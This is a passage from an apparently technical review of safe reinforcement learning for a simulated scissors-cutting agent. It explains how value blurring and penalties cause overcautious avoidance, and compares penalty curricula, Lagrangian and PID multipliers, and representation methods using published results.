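The same experiments suggest that giving future rewards more weight makes the problem harder. As Yang and colleagues raised the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.99, the true value function gained more high-frequency detail, because small differences in the starting state could lead to large differences many steps later. The surgical agents' discount factor is even higher, at 0.995.

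In *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features*, Li and Pathak (2021) built a grid of 64 by 64 squares, a quarter of them lava. An agent would earn 1 for every step at a goal and lose 1 for every step on lava. They calculated the true value of each action and trained a three-layer network to reproduce these values. The network blurred together the values of neighbouring squares, so narrow safe corridors between lava squares appeared as bad as the lava, and an agent relying on the network could not have got through them.

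Once Li and Pathak re-encoded the input as a set of waves, a network of about the same size reproduced the map exactly with the same amount of training. The original input therefore already contained enough information. This is the clearest evidence that blurring alone can close off a safe passage. It doesn't show the effect of penalty size, because the penalty stayed at 1, or of exploration, because the network copied a finished answer.

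Blurring can also help, because a network that can fit a sharp boundary can also fit a false one, for example around a single penalty caused by a simulator fault. Li and Pathak found that on standard control tasks their encoding worked best when tuned to favour smooth functions, because this filtered out errors in the network's own targets. Yang and colleagues instead think the main problem is that value networks usually miss real detail rather than fit noise.

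The best capacity for fine detail in a network may depend on the task. In *Beyond ReLU* (2025), a network with a modest capacity excelled at balancing a pole on a cart, while one with more capacity collapsed. On a harder task, swinging up a two-part arm, the extra capacity led to a better policy. Cutting along a line probably needs sharpness at the edge of the line and smoothness nearly everywhere else.

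### How avoidance cuts off the data

Learning also slows down where examples are scarce. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, proved that, for inputs on a circle, the time a simple network needs to learn a wave is proportional to

frequency² / density of the data

Doubling the frequency quadruples the training time, and halving the data in a region doubles it there. Their experiments suggest that frequency matters even more when the inputs have more dimensions. These results may overstate the difficulty with camera images, because pictures of the cloth vary in relatively few ways. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies can become easier to learn when the data lie on a complicated low-dimensional surface within a larger space.

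The avoidance loop reduces the density at the boundary. It begins once the network has learned that cuts near the line are bad on average, but not which of them are bad. In the two-observation example with a similarity of 0.9 and a penalty of 20g, an agent that cuts only through its 5% random picks would take as long to complete the 23 units of training as it would normally take to complete 460. *CACTO-BIC* argues that the regions around a jump in value offer great potential for improving the policy, but a cautious agent avoids them.

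Blurring thus leads to avoidance, which preserves the blurring, so a temporary learning error can last for the rest of a training run. This is also why the size of the penalty matters more in practice than in the table of training times. The table is based on a steady supply of cuts, which a larger penalty reduces.

Stored experience can help because an agent can keep training on its earlier good and bad cuts after it has stopped cutting. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, more passes through the same data were enough. But the stored cuts have to include both sides of the boundary. Extra updates can also hurt performance. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of updates per step, a standard network did better at making a two-legged robot run but failed completely with a four-legged one. PPO can't reuse old cuts because it learns only from fresh attempts.

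### When caution is correct

If q is above g/P after the agent has used everything it has observed and remembered, refusing to cut is the best policy for the given rewards, and an agent trained for longer would still refuse. A designer who wants more cutting has to lower the penalty or give the agent better information. If q is below g/P and the agent still refuses, it has made a learning error.

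An agent may refuse to make safe cuts because the images don't distinguish them from unsafe ones, or because its network blurs a difference that the images do show. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases. In a simulator, a designer can try to tell them apart by recording the blade's true position with every image and training a second network to predict violations from the images alone. If the second network reliably identifies safe cuts that the agent refuses to make, the agent is wrong to refuse them. If it fails, the result is less conclusive, because the second network may be blurring the same difference.

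Dey, Dasgupta and Dey give an example of misplaced caution in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization*. A robot on a small grid is looking for the shortest path to a treasure, and that path runs beside a volcanic crater. After the robot falls in several times from the square next to the crater, its policy may settle on a much longer path. The robot knows which square it is in, so if its moves have predictable results, it could pass the crater without risk. In the lava grid, however, a random move replaced the agent's choice 20% of the time, so keeping some distance from the lava was correct. The blurred values would have added unnecessary caution.

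Island Navigation also belongs with the learning errors, since the image contained everything the agents needed. The cloth exercise is harder to classify. The agents that received numbers had only ten points describing a deformed path, so some of their uncertainty came from missing information. For the agents that received images, we don't know whether 64 by 64 pixels were too few to locate the edge of the line or whether the network hadn't learned to use them.

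Psychologists have tried to separate the same two causes in people. In *Value generalization in human avoidance learning* (Norbury, Robbins and Seymour, 2018), participants saw flower-like shapes, some of which were dangerous. A dangerous shape usually led to an electric shock in the laboratory or a small loss of money online, unless the participant pressed an escape button. Every five presses added one extra shock or loss, so by the rule above, pressing was worthwhile when the chance of a bad outcome was over 20%. A few harmless shapes looked so much like a dangerous one that laboratory participants would mistake them for it about a quarter of the time.

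Laboratory participants escaped from these look-alikes on 22% of trials, about as often as expected if they had only mistaken one shape for another. But the detailed pattern of their responses was best explained by assuming that bad outcomes also lowered the value of similar shapes they could tell apart. Online participants escaped from look-alikes on 63% of trials, but the shapes may have been harder to tell apart because Norbury and colleagues couldn't control participants' screens or attention. In both groups, the effects of bad outcomes spread to similar shapes more than ten times as widely as those of neutral outcomes.

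Verra, Spitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, varied how similar the shapes were, adjusting them for each of 140 participants so that the participant could tell neighbouring shapes apart either 60% or 80% of the time. They then paired one shape with a recorded scream. Someone who mistakes a harmless shape for the dangerous one should rate it as fully dangerous on some trials and harmless on others. Someone who recognises the difference but expects similar shapes to have similar results should give ratings in between. The second description fitted better in about 85% of cases. But participants only rated the danger and lost nothing by being cautious, so the experiment has no equivalent of a penalty range.

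These results don't carry over directly to neural networks, because a standard network has no separate setting for how widely bad outcomes spread. It spreads gains and penalties in the same proportion, so penalties have a greater effect only because they are larger.

None of the reinforcement-learning experiments above varied both the similarity of safe and unsafe observations and the size of the penalty. Island Navigation comes closest, but Mani and colleagues varied only the observation there. The claim that similarity narrows the range of workable penalties therefore rests on the arithmetic and on separate evidence about blurring.

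The corridor would be a simple way to test this. A researcher could start the blade equally often at every position, add a known error to the position the agent receives, and train agents with a range of penalties. At an error of 0.5 millimetres, well-trained agents should stop cutting when the penalty reaches about 22g. If they stopped at 5g, the difference would come from a learning error, and forcing them to practise more cuts should shrink it. At an error of 1 millimetre, they should stop at about 3.2g however much they practise.

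## Changing the penalty during training

In a penalty curriculum, penalties start small and grow as the agent improves. This can help because a skilled agent keeps cutting under penalties that would make a clumsy one stop. In the LapGym paper, Scheikl and colleagues suggest this approach for look-alike states, using the cloth exercise as an example. They didn't try it there, but refer to their work on a different surgical task.

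### The tissue-retraction study

Scheikl, Tagliabue and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation*, trained a simulated gripper to take hold of a flap of tissue and pull it back until a target underneath came into view. Until the gripper had hold of the tissue, the agent faced two penalties. One was for trying to leave the workspace, and its weight rose steadily from 0 to 0.2 over ten million training steps. The other was for colliding with the tissue:

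collision penalty per step = w × distance to the grasping point / diagonal of the workspace

The weight w rose from 0 to 10 over the same period. The diagonal is about 243 millimetres, so the penalty for a collision 24 millimetres from the grasping point was about 0.02 per step after 200,000 steps, 0.2 after two million and 1 at the end. A successful grasp gave a one-time reward of 1.

The agent learned to grasp after about 200,000 steps and to do the whole task after about two million, "yet with many safety violations". As the penalties grew, the violations became rarer while success continued to improve, reaching 100% in simulation. This is what a curriculum should achieve, but the study reports no run without one, so we don't know whether a constant penalty would have worked as well.

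The shape of the collision penalty may also have helped. The gripper has to touch the tissue to grasp it, and the reward barely penalised this contact. Within 3 millimetres of the grasping point, the collision penalty was at most 0.12 per step, even at full weight. PPO's learning rate also fell as the penalties rose, so the heaviest penalties came when the policy was changing least.

The study's headline result is a 50% success rate on a real robot, with a silicone sheet as the tissue. Scheikl and colleagues had trained one policy on plain simulated images and another on simulated images that a second network had translated to look real. They then ran both on the robot from 32 starting positions:

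| Training images | Images during the test | Successes | Average steps in collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated, following the real gripper | 32 of 32 | 2.9 |
| Translated | Translated, following the real gripper | 25 of 32 | 12.2 |
| Translated | Real | 16 of 32 | 14.6 |
| Translated | Real, after translation | 13 of 32 | 18.1 |

The 50% result mainly measures how well a policy copes with real images. Both policies trained under the same penalty schedule, and the one that received plain simulated images succeeded every time, so we can learn little about the curriculum from the failures. But they show that careful behaviour can break down when the images change. Scheikl and colleagues suspect the translated images made it harder for the policy to work out the state of the scene. They also note that longer movements led to more collisions, because their simulation tolerated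 contact better than the real robot did.

### Schedules in other tasks

Some designers leave out part of the reward at first. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) trains an agent on the task reward alone, then switches to the full reward once its training loss has stayed below a threshold for a set number of steps. The agent stores both rewards for every step, so it can still learn from experience from before the switch.

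*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) compares this kind of curriculum with training on the full reward from the start. The curriculum made the results much less sensitive to the weights of the behaviour terms, the parts of the reward that concern how a robot acts rather than whether it succeeds. It worked best when the agent could learn the task but the behaviour terms conflicted with the exploration it needed. This is better evidence than the tissue study, which lacked such a comparison, but behaviour terms are not always penalties for violations.

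Yun and colleagues used a simple version of the same idea for one of their comparison agents, a simulated drone with a penalty for leaving its safe region. To avoid poor early exploration, they started its training from a policy that had already learned to follow the path without the penalty. In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026), penalties for collisions and leaving the road start at their ordinary size and increase, while a reward for progress shrinks to zero.

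Changing the penalty gradually may work better than changing it suddenly. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports 1,058 falls for a simulated four-legged robot under a steady schedule, 5,796 under a schedule with four jumps, and 30,305 with no schedule. But the schedules changed a radius in a method with recovery interventions, so this is only indirect evidence about penalties.

A small fixed penalty is sometimes enough. *TherapyGym* (2026), which trains therapy chatbots, tried penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. The two largest often made the total reward negative early in training and restricted exploration too much. Removing the penalty raised the violation rate from 0.13 to 0.43. A constant penalty of 0.1 preserved the chatbot's skills and kept violations low. A curriculum might have made the larger penalties usable, since they caused problems early in training.

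### How fast the penalty can rise

The two-observation example from the previous section gives a rough speed limit. The network there has to learn different values for a safe cut and an unsafe one, although it treats their images as 90% similar. Whenever the penalty rises, the network needs time to attach the increase to the unsafe image alone. Until then, half of the part it hasn't yet attached lowers its estimate for the safe cut. The agent keeps making safe cuts as long as this unattached part stays below 2g, where g is again the gain from a cut. The network attaches it at a rate of 1 − k, where k is the similarity, so the penalty can rise by up to

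2(1 − k)g per unit of training

At a similarity of 0.9, that is 0.2g per unit, and the penalty takes 100 units to grow from 0 to 20g. An agent that faces 20g from the start and cuts only through its 5% random picks needs about 460 units. At a similarity of 0.99, both numbers are ten times as large.

The advantage disappears for very heavy penalties. At a similarity of 0.9, growing the penalty to 200g takes 1,000 units, compared with about 920 for the agent with random picks. But PPO doesn't pick a fixed share of its actions at random, so an agent trained with it may stop cutting and never recover.

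### Letting violations set the penalty

A fixed schedule raises the penalty whether or not the agent has improved. The alternative is to measure the violations and adjust the penalty accordingly, which requires a target. A constrained Markov decision process provides one by keeping safety costs separate from the reward:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R is its expected return, J_C is its expected safety cost and d is the limit on that cost. For the scissors, J_C could be the average number of bad cuts per attempt, and d could be 5. A surgeon can much more easily judge whether five bad cuts per attempt are acceptable than whether P should be 3 or 30.

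The Lagrangian method turns the limit back into a penalty. It combines return and cost in one expression, with a multiplier λ that is never negative:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ [J_C(π) − d]

For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so maximising L means maximising J_R − λJ_C. This is equivalent to giving the agent a penalty of λ for every violation, so λ plays the role of P.

To find the right λ, training adjusts the policy to raise L and the multiplier to lower it. If the cost is above the limit, raising λ lowers L, and it can do so without end, so no policy that breaks the limit can be the solution. If the cost is below the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the ordinary return. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d). A small step downhill is therefore

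λ ← max(0, λ + η [J_C − d])

where η is the step size. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.1 and the limit is five bad cuts. An untrained agent makes 25 bad cuts per attempt, 20 too many, so λ rises to 2. The agent then makes 15, and λ rises to 3. At seven bad cuts λ reaches 3.2, and at three, which is below the limit, it falls back to 3.

This lets the agent escape the avoidance loop. If it stops cutting, its cost is 0 and λ falls by 0.5 per update. From 3.2, the penalty would be gone after seven updates, and cutting would be worthwhile again. A fixed penalty or one that only rises doesn't allow this. (The Minmax penalty also adapts, but to the agent's value estimates.) However, the escape requires a limit above zero. With d = 0, the cost can never be below the limit, so λ can never fall. If the designer allows no bad cuts at all, the scissors may therefore stop cutting again.

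### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Researchers had used multipliers in constrained decision problems for years before *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) built them into the reward as an adaptive penalty. At each step the agent receives r − λc, where r is the task reward, c is the cost and λ is the multiplier. The value estimates change fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, so the policy has time to respond to each penalty.

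Tessler and colleagues prove that this process settles on a policy that respects the limit, provided that an agent reducing its cost can't get stuck above the limit. The proof doesn't guarantee that the policy does the task well. They give the example of a robot that satisfies the limit by applying no torque.

They tested the method on six simulated robots whose average motor torque had to stay below 25%, to prolong the life of the motors. The results for two of them show why a fixed penalty is hard to choose:

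| Penalty weight | Two-legged runner: torque | Return | Four-legged robot: torque | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 2,990 | 36.7% | 1,313 |
| 0.00001 | 40.8% | 2,462 | 35.9% | 1,234 |
| 0.1 | 13.9% | −0.4 | 16.6% | 1,012 |
| 100 | 13.9% | −2.4 | 16.7% | 957 |
| Adaptive | 26.7% | 1,547 | 15.2% | 1,032 |

A fixed penalty weight of 0.1 worked for the four-legged robot, but the runner learned no useful behaviour with it. With the adaptive penalty, the runner achieved a reasonable return, although its torque ended slightly above the limit. On the third robot, a two-legged walker, a fixed weight of 0.1 did better than the adaptive penalty, with a return of 824 against 592.

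Tessler and colleagues also didn't try any fixed weight between 0.00001 and 0.1, a 10,000-fold range, and a weight in that range might have matched the adaptive result. The adaptive method offers a way to find a suitable penalty in a single run. Tessler and colleagues think a large fixed penalty may lead an agent to ignore the task early in training, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

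*Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR Blogposts) repeated the runner experiment with a different implementation based on PPO. The adaptive penalty again produced a robot that ran within the limit, and at fixed weights of 10 and 100 the robot stopped applying torque. But a weight of 1 still gave a return of about 1,500, whereas 0.1 was already too high in the original study. PPO's limit on policy changes may have weakened the penalty's effect, according to the post. A penalty weight that works in one implementation may therefore not work in another, even on the same task.

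### Oscillation and PID control

In the worked updates, λ is still 3 when the bad cuts have fallen to three per attempt. The agent keeps getting more cautious while λ gradually falls. By the time cutting is attractive again, the penalty may be too low, so the bad cuts rise above the limit and the cycle repeats. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace this to the update rule, which adds up past excesses and so reacts late.

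Engineers know this as integral control, and often combine it with two other terms. A proportional term responds to the current excess and a derivative term responds to its rate of change, hence the name PID. The rule becomes

λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × sum of excesses + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The sum can't fall below zero, and the last term is zero when the cost is falling. With K_I = 0.1, K_P = 0.2 and no derivative term, the same sequence of bad cuts gives:

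| Bad cuts per attempt | Excess over the limit of 5 | λ, integral term only | λ with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 15 | 10 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | −2 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 1 | −4 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The proportional term raises the penalty more at first and lowers it sooner. The derivative term can raise the penalty before the agent reaches the limit. If bad cuts rise from one to four, a K_D of 0.2 adds 0.6 to the penalty, even though four is still allowed.

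In Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues found that the plain method oscillated or was slow to get back to the limit in most environments. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations while keeping returns high over a wide range of settings, and the derivative term removed overshoot. Making the integral term respond faster also stopped the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extremes and returns fell.

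For cutting, however, a fast response has a drawback. In the table, the proportional term triples the first penalty, when the agent is least skilled. A curriculum does the opposite. PID control responds to the number of violations, regardless of whether the agent has learned the task.

The controller settings can also be hard to choose. *LOCU* (2026) found that PID control tracked several safety limits at once fairly stably only in a narrow range of settings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, which reduced oscillation in simulation.

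*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses a more extreme version of the problem. Because L is linear in the multiplier λ, solving for λ exactly with the policy fixed sets it to zero when the cost is below the limit and to its maximum when the cost is above it. Their method avoids this switching and met the average cost limit in all six settings they tested.

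### Constraint-sensitive methods

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, adjust the penalty to how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy. When the cost is above its limit, they use an effective multiplier of

λ + α × excess / (‖∇g‖² + ε)

The gradient norm ‖∇g‖ measures how much a small change in the network's parameters changes the cost. The setting α lies between 0 and 1, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With an excess of 10 and α = 0.3, the extra penalty is 0.75 if the gradient norm is 2, but only 0.12 if it is 5. The correction is gentler where small parameter changes have large effects on the cost, so the policy is less likely to overshoot. The extra penalty is zero when the cost is below the limit.

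Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. These are some of the results, with the return first and the cost after the slash:

| Task | Plain Lagrangian with PPO | PID | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 23.8 / 23.7 |
| Pressing buttons | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| One-legged hopper | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
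| Two-legged runner | 1,841 / 24.6 | 2,798 / 24.2 | 2,008 / 15.5 |

Among the methods that kept to the limit, CSPO had the best returns in all four navigation tasks (two of which appear in the table), but not with the runner. PID did surprisingly badly at navigation, given Stooke and colleagues' results in similar tasks. The implementation or the controller settings may explain the difference.

CSPO's main weakness for cutting is that it needs accurate estimates of the cost gradient. Belouadah and colleagues warn that these estimates become noisy when costs are rare or change abruptly, as they do at the edge of a line. They also used a different α for each kind of task, 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion.

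*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) keeps penalties the same size but changes how the policy learns from them. At each update, the method finds a nearby policy that performs worse, calculates the gradient there and applies it to the current policy. In a simplified case where the policy's actions follow a bell curve, this gives rare bad actions more influence and rare good actions less. With the paper's example settings, an action three standard deviations from the average counts about 30% more than usual if it goes badly and about 24% less if it goes well.

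Mani and colleagues added this rule to four safe-learning algorithms and tested them on four navigation and locomotion tasks. They measured the cost over all of training, which a comparison of finished policies would miss. The rule improved safety, performance or both, and reduced the number of episodes with very high costs. It also helped PID control at every starting value of λ they tried. But it could hurt an agent that has almost stopped cutting, because good cuts are then rare and the agent would learn less from them.

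### Early habits and early damage

An agent that first learns without penalties may learn a careless way of doing the task and keep it. In principle, PPO can train away such a habit quickly. If each round lowers an action's probability by a fifth, the probability falls from 90% to 1% in about 20 rounds, or some 20,000 steps with the tissue study's batch size. But the agent also has to discover a safer alternative, which is harder once its policy has become less random. The primacy bias that Nikishin and colleagues found is another reason to expect early experience to have a lasting effect.

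The experiments so far are fairly reassuring. Violations fell in the tissue study, and the runner with the adaptive penalty ended with its torque close to the limit, even though the penalty started at zero. But a robot can reduce its torque a little at a time. An agent that has learned an entirely wrong approach to the line may have to perform worse before it improves, and neither study tested that case.

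Early damage is a more serious objection on real hardware, because both a curriculum and a multiplier that starts at zero allow violations at first. Starting with a high penalty reduces them but risks the avoidance loop. Stooke and colleagues point out that convergence proofs for the Lagrangian method rely on a slowly changing multiplier, so the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports training violation rates of 67% to 83% for standard methods, compared with about 0.2% when a safety filter corrected the agent's actions. Even in a simulator, it may be better to find successful movements first, as Braun and colleagues do, than to let the agent start by making mistakes.

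### When the observations are identical

Suppose the agent receives the same image 40 times per attempt, and the blade is off the line in a quarter of those cases. If the agent always cuts, it makes 30 good cuts and ten bad ones. To meet a limit of five bad cuts, it can cut only half the time. That also reduces the good cuts to 15, so there are still three good cuts for every bad one.

The multiplier λ is also likely to swing back and forth in this case. The agent's best choice switches from always cutting to never cutting when λ passes 4g. The policy that meets the limit exactly is optimal only at that value, so small changes in λ push the agent towards one extreme or the other.

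Some methods use a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state. This could concentrate the penalty on dangerous states, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that generalisation can make the network penalise safe regions near hazards too heavily. Generalisation can therefore blur the penalty as well as the value estimates.

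A curriculum can help while the network is still learning to use a visible difference between safe and unsafe states. If the images don't show a difference, the observations have to change. In the tissue study, Scheikl and colleagues tried several camera positions, and the agent couldn't learn the task at all from some of them. To a person, the views from those positions often looked much the same as the views that worked.

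## Helping the agent tell safe states from unsafe ones

### Finer images and depth

The most direct way to help an agent tell look-alike states apart is to give it more detailed images. In the exercise where the agent pulls on tissue to line up a mark with a target, Scheikl and colleagues found that doubling the image resolution raised success from 40% to 100% at a tolerance of 2 millimetres, but only sped up learning at 5 millimetres. The benefit also depended on the mark changing position between attempts, because when it stayed in one place, the agent could learn a single way of pulling the tissue and ignore the mark.

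The same change made no difference in the reaching exercise with the two spheres, partly because moving a sphere sideways shifts it across the picture, while moving it towards the camera only makes it look slightly larger. Suppose a sphere 16 millimetres wide appears 10 pixels wide from 200 millimetres away. Moving it 10 millimetres sideways shifts its image by about 6 pixels, but moving it 10 millimetres closer widens the image by only half a pixel. Doubling the resolution turns that half pixel into one pixel, which is still easy to miss.

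The other likely reason is the size of the network's image filters, which suits the marks in the tissue exercise better. The first layer processes patches of 8 by 8 pixels at intervals of four pixels. A larger image also requires a larger network, which slowed learning in the reaching exercise. If the image layers add no padding at the edges, the last one outputs a 4 by 4 grid for the coarse image and a 12 by 12 grid for the fine one, so the next layer has nine times as many inputs. Different filter sizes might have helped, but Scheikl and colleagues didn't try any.

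They tried adding depth, so that each pixel also carried its distance from the camera. In the reaching exercise, this helped with the largest target at either resolution, but with a medium-sized one only at the finer resolution. In most other exercises, depth raised success by only about 5% to 10%.

An agent cutting cloth with scissors has to know both how far the blade is to the side of the line and whether the cloth is between the jaws. If a finer image halved the position error, the largest workable penalty could rise several hundredfold, as in the two-millimetre corridor, whereas a penalty curriculum can't raise that limit.

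In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) present a set of simulated navigation and movement tasks with 64 by 64 pixel images, and conclude that learning safe policies from pixels "remains largely unsolved". Their software can give the policy and the value network different observations, so a designer could train the value network on the simulator's exact positions while the policy receives only images. The value network would then be less likely to blur the boundary between safe and unsafe states. The policy would still have to tell the images apart, because it has to work without exact positions after training.

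### Predicting the next violation

In Island Navigation, also giving the agent its distance to the water kept it exploring. Mani and colleagues replace this distance with a network they call the steps-to-cost model.

After each episode, the method labels every state with the number of actions the agent took between that state and the next violation. If the agent drops a pen at step 30, the state at step 20 gets the label 10. States with no violation ahead get the largest label, called the safety horizon, which was 80 steps in the navigation tasks and 40 in the others. The method then groups the labels into bins of four steps, so a horizon of 40 gives ten bins.

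The model outputs a probability for each bin. Training minimises

loss = −log S_y(s)

where S_y(s) is the probability the model gave to the correct bin y in state s. A probability of 0.5 for the correct bin gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. The policy receives the ten probabilities along with its normal observation. If the observation is an image, the method attaches them to the features that the policy's image layers have extracted.

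A drop at step 30 produces the same labels whether the penalty P is 1 or 100, so raising P doesn't magnify the model's mistakes the way it magnifies the blurring of a value estimate. The ten extra numbers can also make two similar observations easier for the policy to distinguish. In the two-observation example, lowering the similarity from 0.99 to 0.9 reduced the training needed by a factor of ten. But if the images are identical, the model gives both the same probabilities, which don't help the policy tell them apart.

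Mani and colleagues added the model to four safe-learning algorithms. These are the results for constrained policy optimization, the algorithm from their earlier pen experiment:

| Task | Performance without the model | With it | Violations without the model | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | return of 4,154 | 7,176 | 6,667 drops | 4,797 drops |
| Driving in traffic | 9% success | 47% | total cost of 2,715 | 1,997 |
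| Reaching goals | return of 6.3 | 11.6 | 1.61 per 100 steps | 1.49 |
| Pressing buttons | return of 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.64 per 100 steps | 1.53 |

The other three algorithms also improved on both measures in every task, although some of the gains were small. Each result averages only five runs, which often differed widely.

For look-alike states, the most relevant test compared sensors in the goal-reaching task. Without the model, the return fell from 6.5 with lidar, which measures distances directly, to 3.8 with depth images and 2.5 with colour images. With the model, the returns were 11.6, 9.4 and 8.1. The improvement was therefore largest with colour images, where the agent has to work hardest to find out how close a hazard is. Violations fell less, from 2.0 to 1.7 per 100 steps with colour images. (The paper lists this as a 30% drop, but the averages give 15%.)

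These gains don't come from extra inputs alone. When Mani and colleagues replaced the ten probabilities with a single estimate of the risk under the current policy, performance didn't improve. A distribution learned only from the current policy's attempts helped somewhat, but less than one that also used the attempts of earlier policies. The earlier attempts probably gave the model examples from more of the task.

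A later test on recorded traffic gave less consistent results. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) added the model to five algorithms and trained them on scenes from the Waymo and NuPlan datasets. The average cost of collisions and of leaving the road fell for four algorithms on Waymo and for three on NuPlan. But one algorithm's success rate on NuPlan fell from 92% to 74%, and its cost more than doubled.

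Keswani and Bhattacharyya also added random noise to the lidar readings. Agents with the model coped with the noise better, which they attribute to steadier policy outputs. The model receives the same noisy readings as the policy, so it can't recover a distance that the noise has hidden.

The method's labelling is a bigger problem for cutting. A label depends on both where the blade was and what the agent did next. If the blade is on the line and the agent then makes a clumsy snip, the state gets the label 1. If the blade is beside the line and the agent lifts it away without cutting, the state can get the largest label. Early in training, the model may therefore learn more about the agent's clumsiness than about the blade's position. Bins of four steps also hide the difference between a violation at the next step and one three steps away. In the driving task, smaller bins gave better results.

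### Separating the images

Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, train a network to separate safe and unsafe images directly. An encoder turns each image into a code of 50 numbers. Training compares the codes of two images and adds a loss that depends on the distance D between them:

- If both images are safe or both are unsafe, the loss is D².
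- If one is safe and the other unsafe, the loss is the larger of 0 and 10 − D².

When two codes are 2 apart, a pair with the same label adds 4 to the loss, so training pulls the codes together. A pair with different labels adds 6, so training pushes the codes apart until the distance reaches √10, or about 3.2. A second part of the loss trains another network to reconstruct the image from its code, which stops the encoder from discarding everything except the safety label.

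This method can't separate identical images either. Their codes are always the same, so a pair with different labels adds 10 to the loss however long training lasts. But if the images differ by a few pixels, the loss directly pushes the encoder to represent that difference. The push is weaker in an ordinary value network, which can remove most of its error by predicting the average value of the two images.

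Doan and colleagues tested the encoder in small grid worlds where lava lay between the start and the goal. The agent earned a reward only at the goal. It stored the codes of unsafe images it had seen and compared each new image with ten of them. If the average distance was below 2.5, it treated its state as unsafe and checked its next action before taking it.

An existing method that checked actions in every state kept the agent near the start, and the agent never reached the goal. Checking actions only in states that looked unsafe let the agent explore the whole grid. This agent earned the highest return in two of the three levels, although its three runs varied widely in the harder levels. It stepped into the lava more often than the agent that stayed near the start, but far less often than agents without checks.

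The agent's policy still received the ordinary image, and the codes only determined when to check an action. The experiment therefore shows that an encoder can separate safe and unsafe images well enough to trigger a check. We don't know whether a policy that received the codes would learn a sharper boundary.

### Penalties that warn in advance

A designer can also penalize predicted danger in the reward, so that the agent loses some reward before it commits a violation. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, explain the need for this with the example of a robot barber. A reward for a closer shave encourages the robot to press the razor closer and at a steeper angle, but contains no warning that slightly more pressure will cut the customer.

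Their method trains a fear model F to predict the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the last few states before it go into a danger buffer, and the earlier states of the episode go into a safe buffer. The model trains on equal numbers of both. Its output then lowers the target that Q-learning uses for its estimates:

target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

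The fear factor, λ, sets how much predicted danger lowers the target. With λ = 40, a predicted danger of 25% lowers the target by 10. The formula leaves out the discount factor. Lipton and colleagues found that training was more stable when they raised λ gradually from zero, as in a penalty curriculum.

The method is designed to keep agents from forgetting how to avoid violations. Once an agent has learned to avoid a violation, it stops collecting examples of it, and the old ones eventually make up almost none of its training data. The network's estimates can then drift until the agent commits the violation again. A larger penalty doesn't prevent this, because it has no effect once the examples are gone, so the method keeps them in a danger buffer.

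In one test, the agent walked on a hill, earned more reward the higher it stood, and fell off if it went too far. A standard agent quickly learned to stop in time, but with further training it went back to walking uphill regardless of its position. All agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In another test, the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart. With a radius of 5 steps, the warning sometimes came too late for the agent to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 20.

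They also tried three Atari games, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the standard agent never scored within the available time, but the agent with the fear model learned to cross. In *Asteroids*, the fear model raised the score and reduced lives lost. In *Seaquest*, it raised the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same, so a fear model doesn't always make an agent safer.

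Sampling equally from both buffers can make the fear model overestimate the danger of look-alike states. Suppose an image of a blade near the line makes up the same share of each buffer. The best prediction for it is then 0.5, even if only one such image in 100 came shortly before a bad cut. Bad cuts become rarer as the agent improves, but the fear model still trains on as many dangerous states as safe ones. A skilled agent could keep receiving half of the maximum warning at every step along the line. Sampling states in proportion to how often they occur would avoid this, but dangerous states would again be a tiny part of the training data.

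### Keeping track of earlier violations

Two states can also look alike because the observation leaves out what has already happened. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that may spend only a limited time in a hazardous area. Two routes to the goal each stay within the limit, but they cross. At the crossing, a robot that has already used most of its allowance must not switch to the other route. Its position is the same whichever way it came, so it can't determine from its position alone whether switching is safe.

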